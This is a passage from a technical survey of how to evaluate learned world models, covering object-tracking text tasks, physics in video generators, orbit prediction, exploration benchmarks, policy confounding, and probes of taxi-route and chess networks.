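The evaluator has to exclude 12 of the 48 possible instructions (three that put the key, six that move the coin and three that remove the watch) from every training text, including texts whose question concerns a different box. Each object still appears in training with at least two operations, and each operation with three objects. The evaluator then compares reserved and familiar pairings in new texts of the same length, so that only the pairing differs.

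This test is easy because the operations treat all objects alike, so a model that treats objects as interchangeable correctly passes it. Combinations are harder when their parts affect one another. Suppose the training texts describe removing objects and putting objects into boxes, but never putting back an object that was removed. These texts fit both the rule that a removed object can return and the rule that it never returns. The two rules first give different results when a text describes removing the key and then putting it into Box 1.

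### Updating the state or assembling the answer

The rule that a removed object never returns is close to the shortcut that Tang and colleagues found in language models, which mark a removed object as something not to name. They also examined how models handle successive changes. A model could update its record of the boxes after every instruction, or it could gather the relevant information only once the question appears. At the end of the text, CodeLlama-13B represented the contents of the queried box but not the location of every object, which suggests that it does the latter. The test could have missed step-by-step updating in two ways, and the researchers checked for both.

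Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts in parallel at the last word of the question. Linear probes at the instructions that change a box's contents didn't find a record of the new contents that the model could fetch later. If the model instead worked through the changes one by one in successive layers while reading the question, the contents before the last change would be easiest to read in earlier layers than the final contents. Both were readable in about the same layers. The older contents were harder to read, which fits the explanation that the probes found them only because old and new contents overlap.

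Long sequences make this harder. When a model reads an instruction to remove the jar from Box 2, it forms a box-specific signal at the box number and a cruder signal at the object's name. Probes read the box-specific signal less accurately for instructions later in the sequence. The cruder signal, which is the one the models use, stayed fairly stable. Tang and colleagues suggest that this is why models track objects better when they write out intermediate steps, since each step covers a shorter stretch of text.

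Erasing the cruder signal repaired many of the errors it had caused. At the best layer, it repaired 66% of CodeLlama-13B's errors on texts that remove an object from a box that doesn't hold it, and 73% of its errors when two boxes hold the same kind of object. It repaired only 24% of the errors on texts that put an object back, probably because those texts also require the model to get the order of the instructions right.

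These models assemble the answer at the end, which counts against them only because it comes with a shortcut that fails on particular combinations. A program that stored the whole text and replayed it for each question would also assemble its answer at the end, but it would always be right. Assembling the answer at the end may also be specific to this kind of text. Other researchers found that small models trained on an artificial version of the task combined changes layer by layer, and Tang and colleagues suspect the difference arises because the boxes texts name every object outright.

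### Balls at unfamiliar speeds

*How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of new values and new combinations, trained video generators from scratch on simple two-dimensional animations. Different sets showed a ball moving sideways at constant speed, two balls colliding, and a ball falling in a curve. The generator was given the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speeds, and had to produce the rest. The researchers measured the average difference between the true speed and the speed in the generated video. Even for a correct video, this difference was 0.010 because of errors in reading speeds from pixels.

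For a ball moving at constant speed within the training range, a small model trained on 30,000 videos had an error of 0.022, and a larger model trained on 3 million had a nearly perfect error of 0.012. Outside the training range, the larger model's error was 0.427. More data didn't reliably reduce the error there. A mid-sized model's error was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

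The physics here is easy to extrapolate, since a baseline that continues the motion of the first three frames would be right at any speed, to within the reading error of about 0.010. The larger model's skill against that baseline is therefore about 1 − 0.427/0.010, or −42. Within the training range, its skill is −0.2, so a model can get a nearly perfect score there just by continuing a line.

Several further experiments suggest that the models imitate similar training cases.

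- When the training speeds were 1.0 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4.0, balls at speeds in between drifted towards one of the two ranges. With a narrower gap, the model interpolated correctly. In collisions, errors were small for new combinations of speeds surrounded by training examples and large for those outside.
- Some models trained on fast balls moving in both directions. Shown a slow ball moving right, they sometimes reversed it.
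- After training on red balls and blue squares, a model shown a blue ball turned it into a square. This happened without exception in 1,400 tests of this kind. Similar conflicts between other properties gave an order of priority, with colour first, then size, speed and shape.

Kang and colleagues call this "case-based" generalisation. The reversed balls are the least clear example. For a ball moving right at a speed of 1.0, the training ball with the nearest velocity moves right at 2.5, not left, so any matching must depend on something other than velocity. The colour experiment is clearer, though the training videos fit both "objects keep their shape" and "blue things are squares", so the result shows which of the two rules the model followed.

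The models did better at recombining familiar objects. Kang and colleagues used eight types of objects that fall and collide, such as jars, bars and balls. Each scene contained four of these types and a red ball, so there were 70 possible sets. They reserved ten sets for testing, and people judged whether the generated videos violated physical laws.

| Sets in training | Training videos | Model parameters | Abnormal, familiar sets | Abnormal, new sets |
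|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 456 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 456 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 456 million | 2% | 10% |
| 60 | 6 million | 89.5 million | 3% | 24% |

The number of videos grew along with the number of sets, but the 3% in the first row suggests that the smallest collection lacked variety more than quantity. The test sets also became more similar to the training sets. The six training sets contain every pair of object types, so a test scene required the model to combine pairs into groups of four. With 60 training sets, at least seven of them share three of the four types in any given test set (16 possible sets do, and at most nine of those can be other test sets). The improvement from 67% to 10% therefore reflects both better generalisation and an easier test. The judges also looked only for impossible events, so they would have passed a video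 that showed a possible but wrong outcome.

### What newer video models have changed

These results come from small models trained only on simple animations. In *PhysWeep*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) tested whether three released video generators, LTX-Video, CogVideoX-5B and DynamiCrafter, fail in the same way. They asked the generators for particular values of gravity, bounciness and four other quantities, then recovered the actual values from the videos. The same method recovered gravity almost perfectly from simulator videos.

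They had two explanations to compare. If θ is the requested value, a model that falls back on one default θ₀, such as Earth's gravity, produces

αθ + (1 − α)θ₀,

with α near 0. A model that imitates the nearest familiar case follows the request up to the edge of the familiar range and stays there beyond it. Before running the test, Khanbayov and Kurban wrote down which outcomes would support each explanation, and one possible outcome was that neither fits.

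That is what they found. In two of the three generators, the gravity in a video depended on the random seed, the number that sets the video's starting noise. Each seed gave its own wrong value, almost regardless of the gravity requested. Averaging over seeds hides this. If three seeds always gave 4, 7 and 19 m/s², the average would be 10, and the model would appear to default to Earth's gravity even though no single video showed it. The finding covers only videos with motion clear enough to measure. These made up 80% of the CogVideoX videos in the main gravity test, but 25% of the DynamiCrafter videos in the bounciness test. The scenes were also plain drawings, very different from the models' training data.

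In *PhysResponse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models on more realistic scenes, such as a sliding book that knocks a can onto a shelf. To estimate the gravity, friction or initial speed in each generated video, they varied these values in a simulator until the simulated motion matched the video. Within scenes, the rank correlation between requested and estimated gravity was between −0.13 and 0.16 for the ten models, compared with 0.77 for correct videos. When asked for the Moon's gravity of 1.62 m/s², the model with the lowest gravity error produced motion that matched a gravity of 11.8 m/s². The no-change baseline, which repeats the first frame, scored better than every model on three measures of visual similarity.

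The most useful part of the test uses pairs of videos that start from the same scene with slightly different conditions. In the simulator, the can falls onto the shelf in only one video of each pair, so a model that ignores the condition gets exactly one of the two right. The best model got both right in 31% of the pairs it could be scored on with one style of prompt and 42% with another, even though the prompts described the expected outcome.

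These models may have failed partly because they did not connect a number in the prompt with motion, which is closer to the problem of wording than to dynamics. That explanation does not apply to Kang and colleagues' models, because the frames themselves showed the speed. When Li and colleagues trained a model further on videos with controlled conditions, its errors also fell for types of interaction missing from that training. So some of what the model learned about gravity, friction and speed carried over to new combinations of objects.

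A video model may also encode more than its videos show. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, trained linear probes on the activations of three generators to distinguish physically possible videos from impossible ones. Probes on the best generator averaged 81% accuracy, while probes on the compressed video that enters the network were right only half the time. The network therefore adds information about what is possible. This supports a form of the encoding claim, but it doesn't support the prediction claim when the output is wrong, because recognising an impossible event is easier than predicting the correct one.

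### A new task that depends only on the state

If a model has learned the state of an environment, it should need only a few examples to learn a new task that depends on that state alone. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a test called an inductive bias probe. The test examines what a model predicts after a little further training, or fine-tuning, and despite its name doesn't read activations. In the boxes world it would work as follows.

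1. Give each of the 256 states a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the model on a few texts, each with the label of the state it ends in.
3. Have it label many new texts.
4. Repeat with new random labels, starting from the original model each time.

"Put the watch into Box 2" and "Put the watch into Box 1. Move the watch from Box 1 to Box 2" lead to the same state if the texts agree otherwise. A model that generalises by state should give them the same label in every repetition. For texts that end in different states, the labels should agree only by chance. Writing m(x) for the fine-tuned model's label for text x and φ(x) for the state the text ends in, the two measures are

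respecting state: P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

distinguishing states: 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)).

Both measures are necessary, because a model that labels every input 1 respects the state perfectly but doesn't distinguish between states. Vafa and colleagues report them on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They tested networks trained on Othello games and on a simpler world, in which an agent moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of five positions. They compared each network with an untrained one that received the same fine-tuning.

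| World | Network | Respecting state, untrained → trained | Distinguishing states, untrained → trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 |
| Line | Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 |
| Othello | LSTM | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Othello | Transformer | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |

On the line, training clearly helped the LSTM, a network that carries a memory from step to step. In Othello, training left the transformer no better at respecting the state and worse at distinguishing states. Yet about 90% of the trained networks' top predictions in Othello were legal moves, and on the line all of them were. The perfect score on the line means little, because staying put is always legal, so a network that only ever predicted staying put would get the same score.

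Vafa and colleagues propose that the networks group states by their legal next moves. On the line, positions 2, 3 and 4 allow the same moves, and two different Othello boards can too. Labels for different states were indeed more alike when the states had the same legal moves. But a network that completely merged positions 2 and 3 would soon make mistakes, because two steps left are legal from position 3 but not from position 2. A network that predicts legal moves well throughout a sequence must therefore keep more information about the state than its legal next moves. The test shows which distinctions fine-tuning picks up most readily, and the network may contain others. The result is still useful, because networks with better scores also learned other new tasks better, such as judging which player has more discs on the edge of the board.

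### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical force

The most striking result concerns planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, given as sequences of positions. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, and did much better than repeating the last position or the orbit's average. If it had learned Newtonian mechanics, its predictions would depend on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The gravitational force follows from the same quantities:

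F ∝ m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them.

The researchers first fine-tuned the network on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the state. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force itself. With 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples, its predictions were poor. After more extensive fine-tuning on 10,000 solar systems, they used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits given numbers, to describe the forces it predicted. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was

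F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)).

This doesn't contain the distance, and neither do two of the other four. It also varies by less than a factor of two, whereas under Newton's law the sun pulls a planet about 6,000 times more weakly at Neptune's distance than at Mercury's.

The formulas are good evidence that the predicted forces don't follow Newton's law, because the same search recovered the law from a model that received the true state. They are weaker evidence for Vafa and colleagues' further conclusion that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. The search returns a formula even when the numbers are mostly error, and the formulas can differ between samples just because the errors do.

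### Kepler's solution and Newton's

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the training set-up caused much of the failure. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it started training with no information about which symbols stood for neighbouring places. After training, a linear readout of a symbol's coordinate reached an R² of only 0.86, so the network lacked the accurate positions it needed to compute distances and forces.

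Liu and colleagues made three changes on a simplified problem with one planet and a fixed sun. They gave the network continuous coordinates and added noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with its own errors. They also varied the context length (the number of past positions the network can use), and this determined what the probes found.

| Context length | Force, R² of the best readout | Shape of the ellipse, R² of the best readout |
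|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the network seems to do what Kepler did, fitting an ellipse to the whole path and continuing along it. With two, it seems to do what Newton did and work out the force. The reason lies in the equation of motion. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration.

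If a planet moves on a circular orbit of radius 1, in the experiment's units, and the time step is 0.2, continuing in a straight line from its last two positions misses the next position by 0.0399. The acceleration term is 0.2² × 1 = 0.04, so a network that predicts accurately from two positions has to add almost exactly this term to the straight-line prediction. The acceleration here equals the force on a planet of unit mass.

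The high force readout is therefore less surprising than it looks. If the activations contain the two known positions and the predicted one, a linear probe can combine them into the force, whatever else the network represents. The result is still informative, because a network given only two positions can't predict the next one by continuing an ellipse and must learn how the force depends on position. But the sun's mass never varied, so the network didn't have to learn how the force depends on mass. The two studies also don't measure quite the same thing, since this evidence comes from probes, while the original failure appeared when a network had to learn a new task.

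Longer contexts gave more accurate long-range predictions, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise. So an evaluator who chose the network with the lowest error would have chosen the Keplerian one. A sudden push on the planet would distinguish the two solutions. The Newtonian network needs only two positions from after the push, at which point the Keplerian one still has 98 positions from the old ellipse in its context.

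### Exploring before the question arrives

All the tests described so far use a network that has already trained on the environment. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can learn new dynamics by exploring. In its protocol, WorldTest, the agent acts in an environment with no reward or goal, and may reset it any number of times. The agent knows what type of question will follow but not the question itself. It then answers by acting in a modified version of the environment, so the test does not depend on how the agent stores what it has learned.

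Their benchmark, AutumnBench, applies this to 43 small grid worlds, including simulated plant growth and versions of simple games. In 17 of them, the same action can have different results. Each world comes with three types of task, for a total of 129.

- In masked-frame prediction, parts of a sequence are hidden, and the agent picks the missing part of the last frame from six options.
- In change detection, one of the rules changes partway through, and the agent has to report the first step at which this shows.
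- In planning, the agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement.

These use the same knowledge in different ways. In the boxes world, the equivalents would be naming the contents of a covered box, noticing that "remove" has stopped working, and getting the apple and the coin into Box 3.

The study compared 517 people with five AI models from 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. People did better than all five on every type of task and came close to the maximum score. They also explored differently. Resets made up about 12.5% of their distinct actions, and after a reset they often repeated much of what they had just done, as someone would to change one thing at a time. Claude never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds.

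The size of the gap is hard to interpret. Twenty people attempted each problem, and the human score is the 80th percentile of their results, while each model had a single attempt. On a problem scored right or wrong, the human score is perfect if at least five of the 20 people are right, which would happen about 95% of the time if each person had a 40% chance. Warrier and colleagues chose this measure because many participants made little effort, but it compares one run of a model with a better-than-typical human result. People also saw coloured grids, while the models read lists of colour names. The models' scores also depended on the wording of the prompt, though the gap remained large with every wording the researchers tried.

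A low score can also reflect poor exploration. An agent that never sees what happens after a reset may lack the observations it needs, however well it reasons. Giving a model the record of a person's exploration before the test would distinguish poor exploration from poor reasoning. The results are for models from 2025 and do not show what current models can do, since several generations have appeared since then.

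### When a failure counts

A finite set of observations always fits more than one rule. The complete transition table of the boxes world has 12,288 rows. If the training texts leave out one row, 256 tables fit the texts, one for each state that could come next. If they leave out 100 rows, about 10²⁴¹ tables fit. A model can therefore learn everything in the texts and still fail on a missing row. Because the rule of the boxes world also covers the missing rows, such a failure weakens the claim that the model has learned that rule, but not the claim that it predicts well in familiar situations.

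Sometimes the training data don't contain enough information for any learner to find the answer. When an object slides across a level surface, its acceleration is −μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity. As Li and colleagues note, only the product of the two can be inferred from the motion. A μ of 0.2 with a g of 9.8 produces the same sliding motion as a μ of 0.4 with a g of 4.9. A model that had seen only sliding objects could predict every slide correctly and still be wrong about how fast something falls. That error would count against a claim that the model has learned gravity, but not against a claim that it has learned how things slide. If its training had included falling objects, the same error would count against both the model and its learning method.

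The Keplerian network is a less extreme case. An ellipse exactly describes an undisturbed orbit, so the network has learned an adequate rule for the situations it trained on. It has therefore learned something about how planets move, but it can't be expected to answer questions about forces or pushes. Grouping Othello boards by their legal moves is adequate for much less, since boards that allow the same moves now can allow different ones a turn later.

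An evaluator who can retrain the model can check whether it failed because it lacked examples or because it never learned a general rule. Suppose a model fails on texts in which an object is removed and then put back, and its training texts included no such case. The evaluator can fine-tune it on 50 texts in which only the key returns, and then test it on texts in which the apple, the coin or the watch returns. If the model now gets these right too, it already treated objects alike and lacked only the information that removed objects can come back. The original failure was then due more to the training texts than to the model. If the model improves only on the key, it has learned another special case, and the original failure counts in full against the claim that it has learned what "put" and "remove" do.

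## Behaviour that differs from the behaviour in the training data

A model can fail when an agent starts to behave differently, even if the wording, objects and questions are familiar. Suppose an agent pushes only unlocked doors. Every push in its records opens a door, so the rule "pushing opens doors" fits all the data. If a second agent doesn't check the locks, and half of the doors it pushes are locked, the rule is wrong for half of the pushes, although the doors work as before.

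### Error as an average over a policy

Let d_π(s,a) be the share of steps at which an agent with policy π is in state s and takes action a. Let e(s,a) be the model's error for that combination, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's error under the policy is then

E(π) = Σ d_π(s,a) · e(s,a),

where the sum covers all combinations of a state and an action.

If we count only pushes, the rule has an error of 0 for unlocked doors and 1 for locked ones. The first agent gives these cases weights of 1 and 0, so E = 0. The second gives them weights of 0.5 and 0.5, so E = 0.5. Any combination with a weight of 0 drops out of the sum, so the rule could have any error on locked doors and still get a perfect score under the first policy, no matter how many records we collect from the first agent.

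If the old policy sometimes visits every combination that the new one visits, its error does give a bound. Suppose the new policy visits no combination more than C times as often as the old one. Then

E(new) ≤ C · E(old).

If one in every 1,000 of the first agent's pushes is against a locked door, the rule's error for that agent is 0.1%. The second agent pushes locked doors 500 times as often, so the bound is 50%, which is exactly the rule's error for the second agent. If the new policy also spends a share u of its steps on combinations that the old one never visits, the bound rises by u.

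An evaluator can estimate u by running the new policy and counting. This is easy in the boxes world, which has 12,288 combinations. With camera images, almost no two observations are identical, so the evaluator has to decide how similar two situations must be to treat one as covering the other.

### How a habit can stand in for the state

In the first agent's records, a push indicates that the door is unlocked, but only because of how the agent chooses its actions. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this kind of link policy confounding. Their main example is a maze in which an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. The agent can see its own location throughout but sees the signal only once.

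An agent that wanders at random has to remember the signal that indicates the right goal. A practised agent always takes the upper path after one signal and the lower path after the other, so it can forget the signal and still reach the right goal every time by relying on its location. If something pushes it onto the other path, its location points to the wrong goal.

The formal definition concerns any summary Φ(s) that keeps some facts about the state and leaves out others. A policy π confounds the summary if, for some state and action,

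Pr^π(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a) ≠ Pr^π(Φ(s′) | do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the same inequality holds for the reward. The "do" means that someone sets the summary from outside, so that every state matching it counts, including states the policy never reaches. With a summary that leaves out the lock, the chance that a push opens the door is 1 in the first agent's records. It is 0.5 if someone places the agent in front of doors of which half are locked and makes it push.

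Suau and colleagues trained agents in the maze with two standard methods and tested them on a version with a patch of ice that slid them from one path to the other. Agents trained with PPO, which learns only from the current policy's experience, at first improved on the icy version, then got worse as their policies settled on particular paths. DQN also learns from stored experience of earlier policies. When it could store 100,000 experiences, its agents did well with and without ice. When it could store only 10,000, almost all of them soon came from the settled policy, and performance on the ice fell.

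More varied behaviour helped. DQN coped with the ice despite the small store if it kept choosing a random action 10% of the time, and PPO coped if random actions replaced 20% of its own. But random actions weren't enough in a second environment, where the agent collects a key at one end of a corridor and opens a door at the other. A practised agent infers from its location that it already has the key. Random actions probably failed to correct this because a few random steps seldom bring the agent to the door without the key.

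These agents learned which actions to take, and the environments were tiny grids, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about models that predict the next state. But the definition covers transitions as well as rewards, and a dynamics model trained on one agent's records faces the same problem. The ice changed the environment, but only to force the agent onto paths that were also possible without it. A follow-up, *Breaking Habits* (2025), distinguishes new trajectories in the same environment from new rewards, observations or transition rules. Evaluators need to make the same distinction, because a model's failure after the rules change doesn't show that it handles new behaviour badly.

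### Taxi routes and two metrics

The best-known test of this kind for sequence models comes from the 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues, which also contains the disc-dropping game. They represented Manhattan as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "SW". They trained three networks to predict the next turn. The first trained on the shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides, the second on routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly altered to imitate traffic, and the third on random walks.

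All three models predicted a legal turn nearly 100% of the time. Vafa and colleagues based a stricter test on the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about formal languages. It implies that two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations, so if they lead to different states, at least one continuation is legal after only one of them.

A box that holds at most three objects is a simple example. The instruction P puts an object in and is illegal if the box is full. T takes an object out and is illegal if the box is empty. The state is the number of objects in the box, from 0 to 3. Both instructions are legal whether the box holds one object or two, so testing only the next instruction can't distinguish these states. Testing the continuation PP does distinguish them, because PP is legal with one object in the box and illegal with two.

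The compression metric uses two histories that lead to the same state, such as P and PPT, which both leave one object in the box. The model should accept the same continuations after both, and it scores 0 for that pair if there is a single mismatch.

The distinction metric uses histories that lead to different states, such as P and PP. Its recall is the share of truly distinguishing continuations that the model accepts after the first history and rejects after the second. Its precision is the share of the model's own distinguishing continuations that truly distinguish the states. Three simple models score as follows for continuations of up to two instructions.

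| Model | Compression, P and PPT | Distinction recall, P and PP |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 1 | 0 |
| Forbids a fourth P but ignores every T | 0 | 1 |
| Counts the objects correctly | 1 | 1 |

The second model rejects PP after PPT because it has already counted two Ps. It separates different states correctly but also separates histories that it should treat alike.

A trained network gives every continuation some probability, so Vafa and colleagues counted a continuation as accepted if each of its steps had a probability above 0.01. They checked 30 sampled continuations for each pair.

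They also tested the networks with detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's turn with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability, always leaving a possible route to the destination. The last three columns of the next table show how many routes were valid at different detour rates.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | No detours | 10% | 75% |
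|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 99% | 6% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 51% |

The random walks also provided the most data, 91 million sequences against 2.9 million for the shortest routes. But the network trained with traffic handled detours no better than the shortest-route network, although it was much larger and had 31 million sequences. The variety of the routes therefore probably mattered more than their number.

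Othello shows the same contrast. Vafa and colleagues tested the two networks from the original Othello-GPT study, one trained on championship games and the other on random legal games, so the training data differed in the players' behaviour but not in the rules. The championship network scored 0.00 on compression and 0.27 on distinction recall, while the random-game network scored 0.98 and 1.00. Both networks played only legal games when they chose every move themselves. When random legal moves replaced 10% of the moves they chose, 5% of the championship network's games stayed legal, compared with 97% of the random-game network's.

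*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) later applied the same idea inside a network, comparing which neurons are active after different histories. It reports that a transformer that writes out intermediate steps does recover the underlying automaton.

### A faithful map and a lost position

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes. The map contained streets that run in impossible directions, and they concluded that the network was far from recovering the real map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the network's activations in *World Modeling in Transformers* and disagreed with that conclusion.

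For 99.6% of the intersections, the researchers could identify the taxi's position from the activations at least 90% of the time. To test whether the network uses this information, they changed the encoded position to another intersection next to the destination. For 94.0% of the intersections they could test, the network's next turn fitted the new position in most trials. They also wrote an intersection into the network and gave the network a turn. For 76.6% of the streets, the signal that grew most was the one for the correct next intersection. The edit doesn't specify the next intersection, so this result is good evidence that the network encodes how the streets connect.

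According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network makes illegal turns when it loses track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections along overlapping directions, so if the signal for the true position is weak, the signal for a wrong one can be stronger. The true signal is weakest when a ride has lasted at least 60 moves and has at least 20 to go. Such steps make up 5.4% of the steps in the rides used to draw the map but only 0.1% in rides like those in the training data, so even if the network were wrong at all of them, its accuracy on the training-like rides would fall by only 0.1 percentage points.

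The compression score has a similar explanation. In all 146 pairs of histories that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, the activations gave the right intersection after both histories, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. When they moved the destination further away without changing the histories, compression fell from 0.983 to 0.167. A low score can therefore come from errors later in a continuation, even if the network represents both histories as leading to the same place.

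Adding the correct position signal after every move raised success on detours from 63.1% to 71.9%. Because this edit supplies the taxi's position, the gain shows that the network can use its map, but not that it can work out the position itself.

The encoding claim therefore looks much stronger than it did in 2024, but only for the random-walk network. For the two networks trained on shortest routes, the same method reliably identified positions at only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections. The transfer claim remains weak for all three networks, because even the random-walk network made an illegal turn on 25.6% of rides in Beckmann and colleagues' detour test.

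### When narrow training looks better

In chess, a network trained on narrow behaviour can look more reliable than one trained on random moves. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 small networks on records of chess games. They played legal moves against the networks and counted the games in which a network replied with an illegal move. One opponent moved at random, and another looked for the move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply.

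A network trained on 16 million human games made an illegal move in 11% of its games against the random opponent, compared with 67% for a network trained on 10 million random games. But each game started with ten moves from the network's own training data. Balogh and Jelasity repeated the test using random openings on the network trained on human games.

| Opening | Illegal move against the random opponent | Illegal move against the searching opponent |
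|---|---|---|
| Ten moves from the training games | 11% | about 39% |
| 20 random moves | 24% | 67% |
| 40 random moves | 36% | 79% |
| 60 random moves | 50% | 86% |

They suggest that the network had looked sound because good moves kept leading it back to familiar positions, which fits the table. The comparison with the network trained on random games is less clear, because many of the networks became very unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. A network that plays well may beat a random opponent long before then, while one that plays at random tends to have longer games and so many more chances to fail.

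### Searching for rare failures

A test that averages over typical behaviour will rarely find a failure that typical behaviour avoids. *Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches for the combinations of conditions and actions where the error, e(s,a) in the earlier formula, is largest, regardless of how much weight a policy gives them.

Their main experiment tests LeWorldModel on PushT, the block-pushing task, with 12,016 valid arrangements of the agent, the block and the goal. For each arrangement they try, they run the model and the simulator with eight random seeds and average the four largest errors. Their search method, BasinLens, chooses the next arrangement from two groups: those for which a statistical model predicts a large or uncertain error, and those that differ in one coordinate from the worst arrangement found so far.

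With 64 tries per run, BasinLens found an arrangement above a fixed error threshold in 54.7% of runs. A standard search that used only the statistical model did so in 40.6% of runs, and random choice did so in 10.9%. The difference between the first two could be due to chance (p = 0.061), but both did far better than random choice.

A search for the largest error also tends to select arrangements whose measured error is high by chance. If 64 arrangements all had a true error of 1.0 and the measurements varied with a standard deviation of 0.2, the highest measurement would be about 1.47 on average. Shi and colleagues therefore tested the selected arrangements again with new seeds. In these new tests, the average error was 1.311, only about 10% higher than the 1.186 for the simulator's default arrangement.

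Nearby arrangements provide stronger evidence. In a separate set of 3,510 arrangements, the average error was 1.252 around the eight worst, compared with 0.608 around eight with medium error and 0.546 around eight chosen at random. The failures therefore extend over small regions.

The main search varied only the starting arrangement, and a fixed policy supplied the actions. Four smaller studies on Atari games varied the opening actions, but in those BasinLens did no better than simpler methods, including random choice. Shi and colleagues also stress that a valid arrangement may be rare in practice. If a model is always wrong in some region but an agent spends only one step in 10,000 there, the region adds 0.01 percentage points to the average error. The region matters more if a planner uses the model, because a planner searches for actions with good predicted outcomes, which may lead it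 to places where the model overestimates how good the outcomes will be.

### Acting on imagined observations

Reka's *WorldModelGym*, a benchmark from the AI company Reka, measures what a model's errors do to an agent that relies on its predictions.

1. The benchmark's designers train a policy until it is good at a task, freeze it, and record its average return R₁ in the real environment.
2. The policy then plays again but sees only the observations that the model predicts. The benchmark carries out each action in both the real environment and the model.
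3. The real environment supplies the second return, R₂, and the score is the retention, R₂/R₁.

A policy that scores 200 points when it acts on the real environment's observations and 150 when it acts on the model's predictions has a retention of 0.75. If the environment is partly random, even a perfect model can predict a future that doesn't happen, so the benchmark gives the model real observations at fixed intervals.

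Freezing the policy prevents it from adapting to the model. An agent trained inside a model can learn to avoid the situations the model gets wrong, so its return stays high even when the model is unreliable. The policy also has to be competent. As Reka points out, a random policy earns the same return whatever observations it receives, so its retention would be about 1 with any model.

Some competent policies hardly depend on their observations. An evaluator could check for this with a static baseline that always shows the policy the first frame. If the policy keeps 60% of its return that way, a retention of 0.75 is only (0.75 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or about 38%, of the possible improvement over this baseline.

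Like any average over one policy, retention doesn't reflect errors in situations that never arise under the frozen policy. To test whether a model handles new behaviour, an evaluator needs several competent policies, including at least one that behaves unlike the agents in the training data. A low score can also exaggerate the model's errors, because one misleading prediction may lead the agent into a situation that its policy can't handle even with real observations. The benchmark records the step at which the real and predicted trajectories diverge, which helps identify such cases.

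### Cases that the data never determined

A model can fail a test because its training data never determined the right answer, as with the missing rows of the boxes world's transition table. This is true of a model trained on the records of the agent that pushes only unlocked doors, so the learning method is not to blame for the failure. The claim that the model has learned how doors respond to pushing is still false, because it is about the doors and not the learning method.

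The reply is much weaker for the taxi networks, because the training data needs to cover only what the dynamics depend on. Whether a turn is legal depends only on the current intersection. The random walks contain 4.7 billion symbols, or about a million for each intersection, so they show the legal turns many times over. The long test rides and the detours mostly added new histories, with unusual lengths and routes. A model that had learned the dynamics would not be affected by those differences, so failures in these tests count in full against the claim. The shortest routes contain far fewer turns, but they probably cover most streets too, since a street is usually the shortest route between its two ends.

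Chess is an intermediate case. Good players avoid both illegal moves and bad ones, so a network that learns only from their next moves can't always tell whether a missing move is illegal or just bad. Balogh and Jelasity make this point about their human games. Those games still contain millions of examples of how each piece moves, so the reply probably applies to some of the illegal moves but not all.

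A model can also express uncertainty about a case that its training data doesn't settle. Suppose the lock is visible, but the training data contains no examples of anyone pushing a locked door. If the model predicts with 99% confidence that the door will open, and it stays shut, the log loss is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. Giving each outcome 50% would reduce the loss to about 0.7. The data doesn't show which outcome is right, but the unfamiliar lock is a reason for caution, so the high confidence is partly a fault in the model.

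The evaluator has to know whether a claim applies only to the range of states and actions that the training data covers or to the whole environment.

| Where the model fails | Claim limited to the training support | Claim about the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Cases common in the training data | Weaker | Weaker |
| Rare cases that the data do cover | Weaker if the claim promises accuracy in every covered case, nearly unchanged if it concerns the average | Weaker |
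| Cases outside the support | Unchanged | Weaker, even if the data left the answer open |
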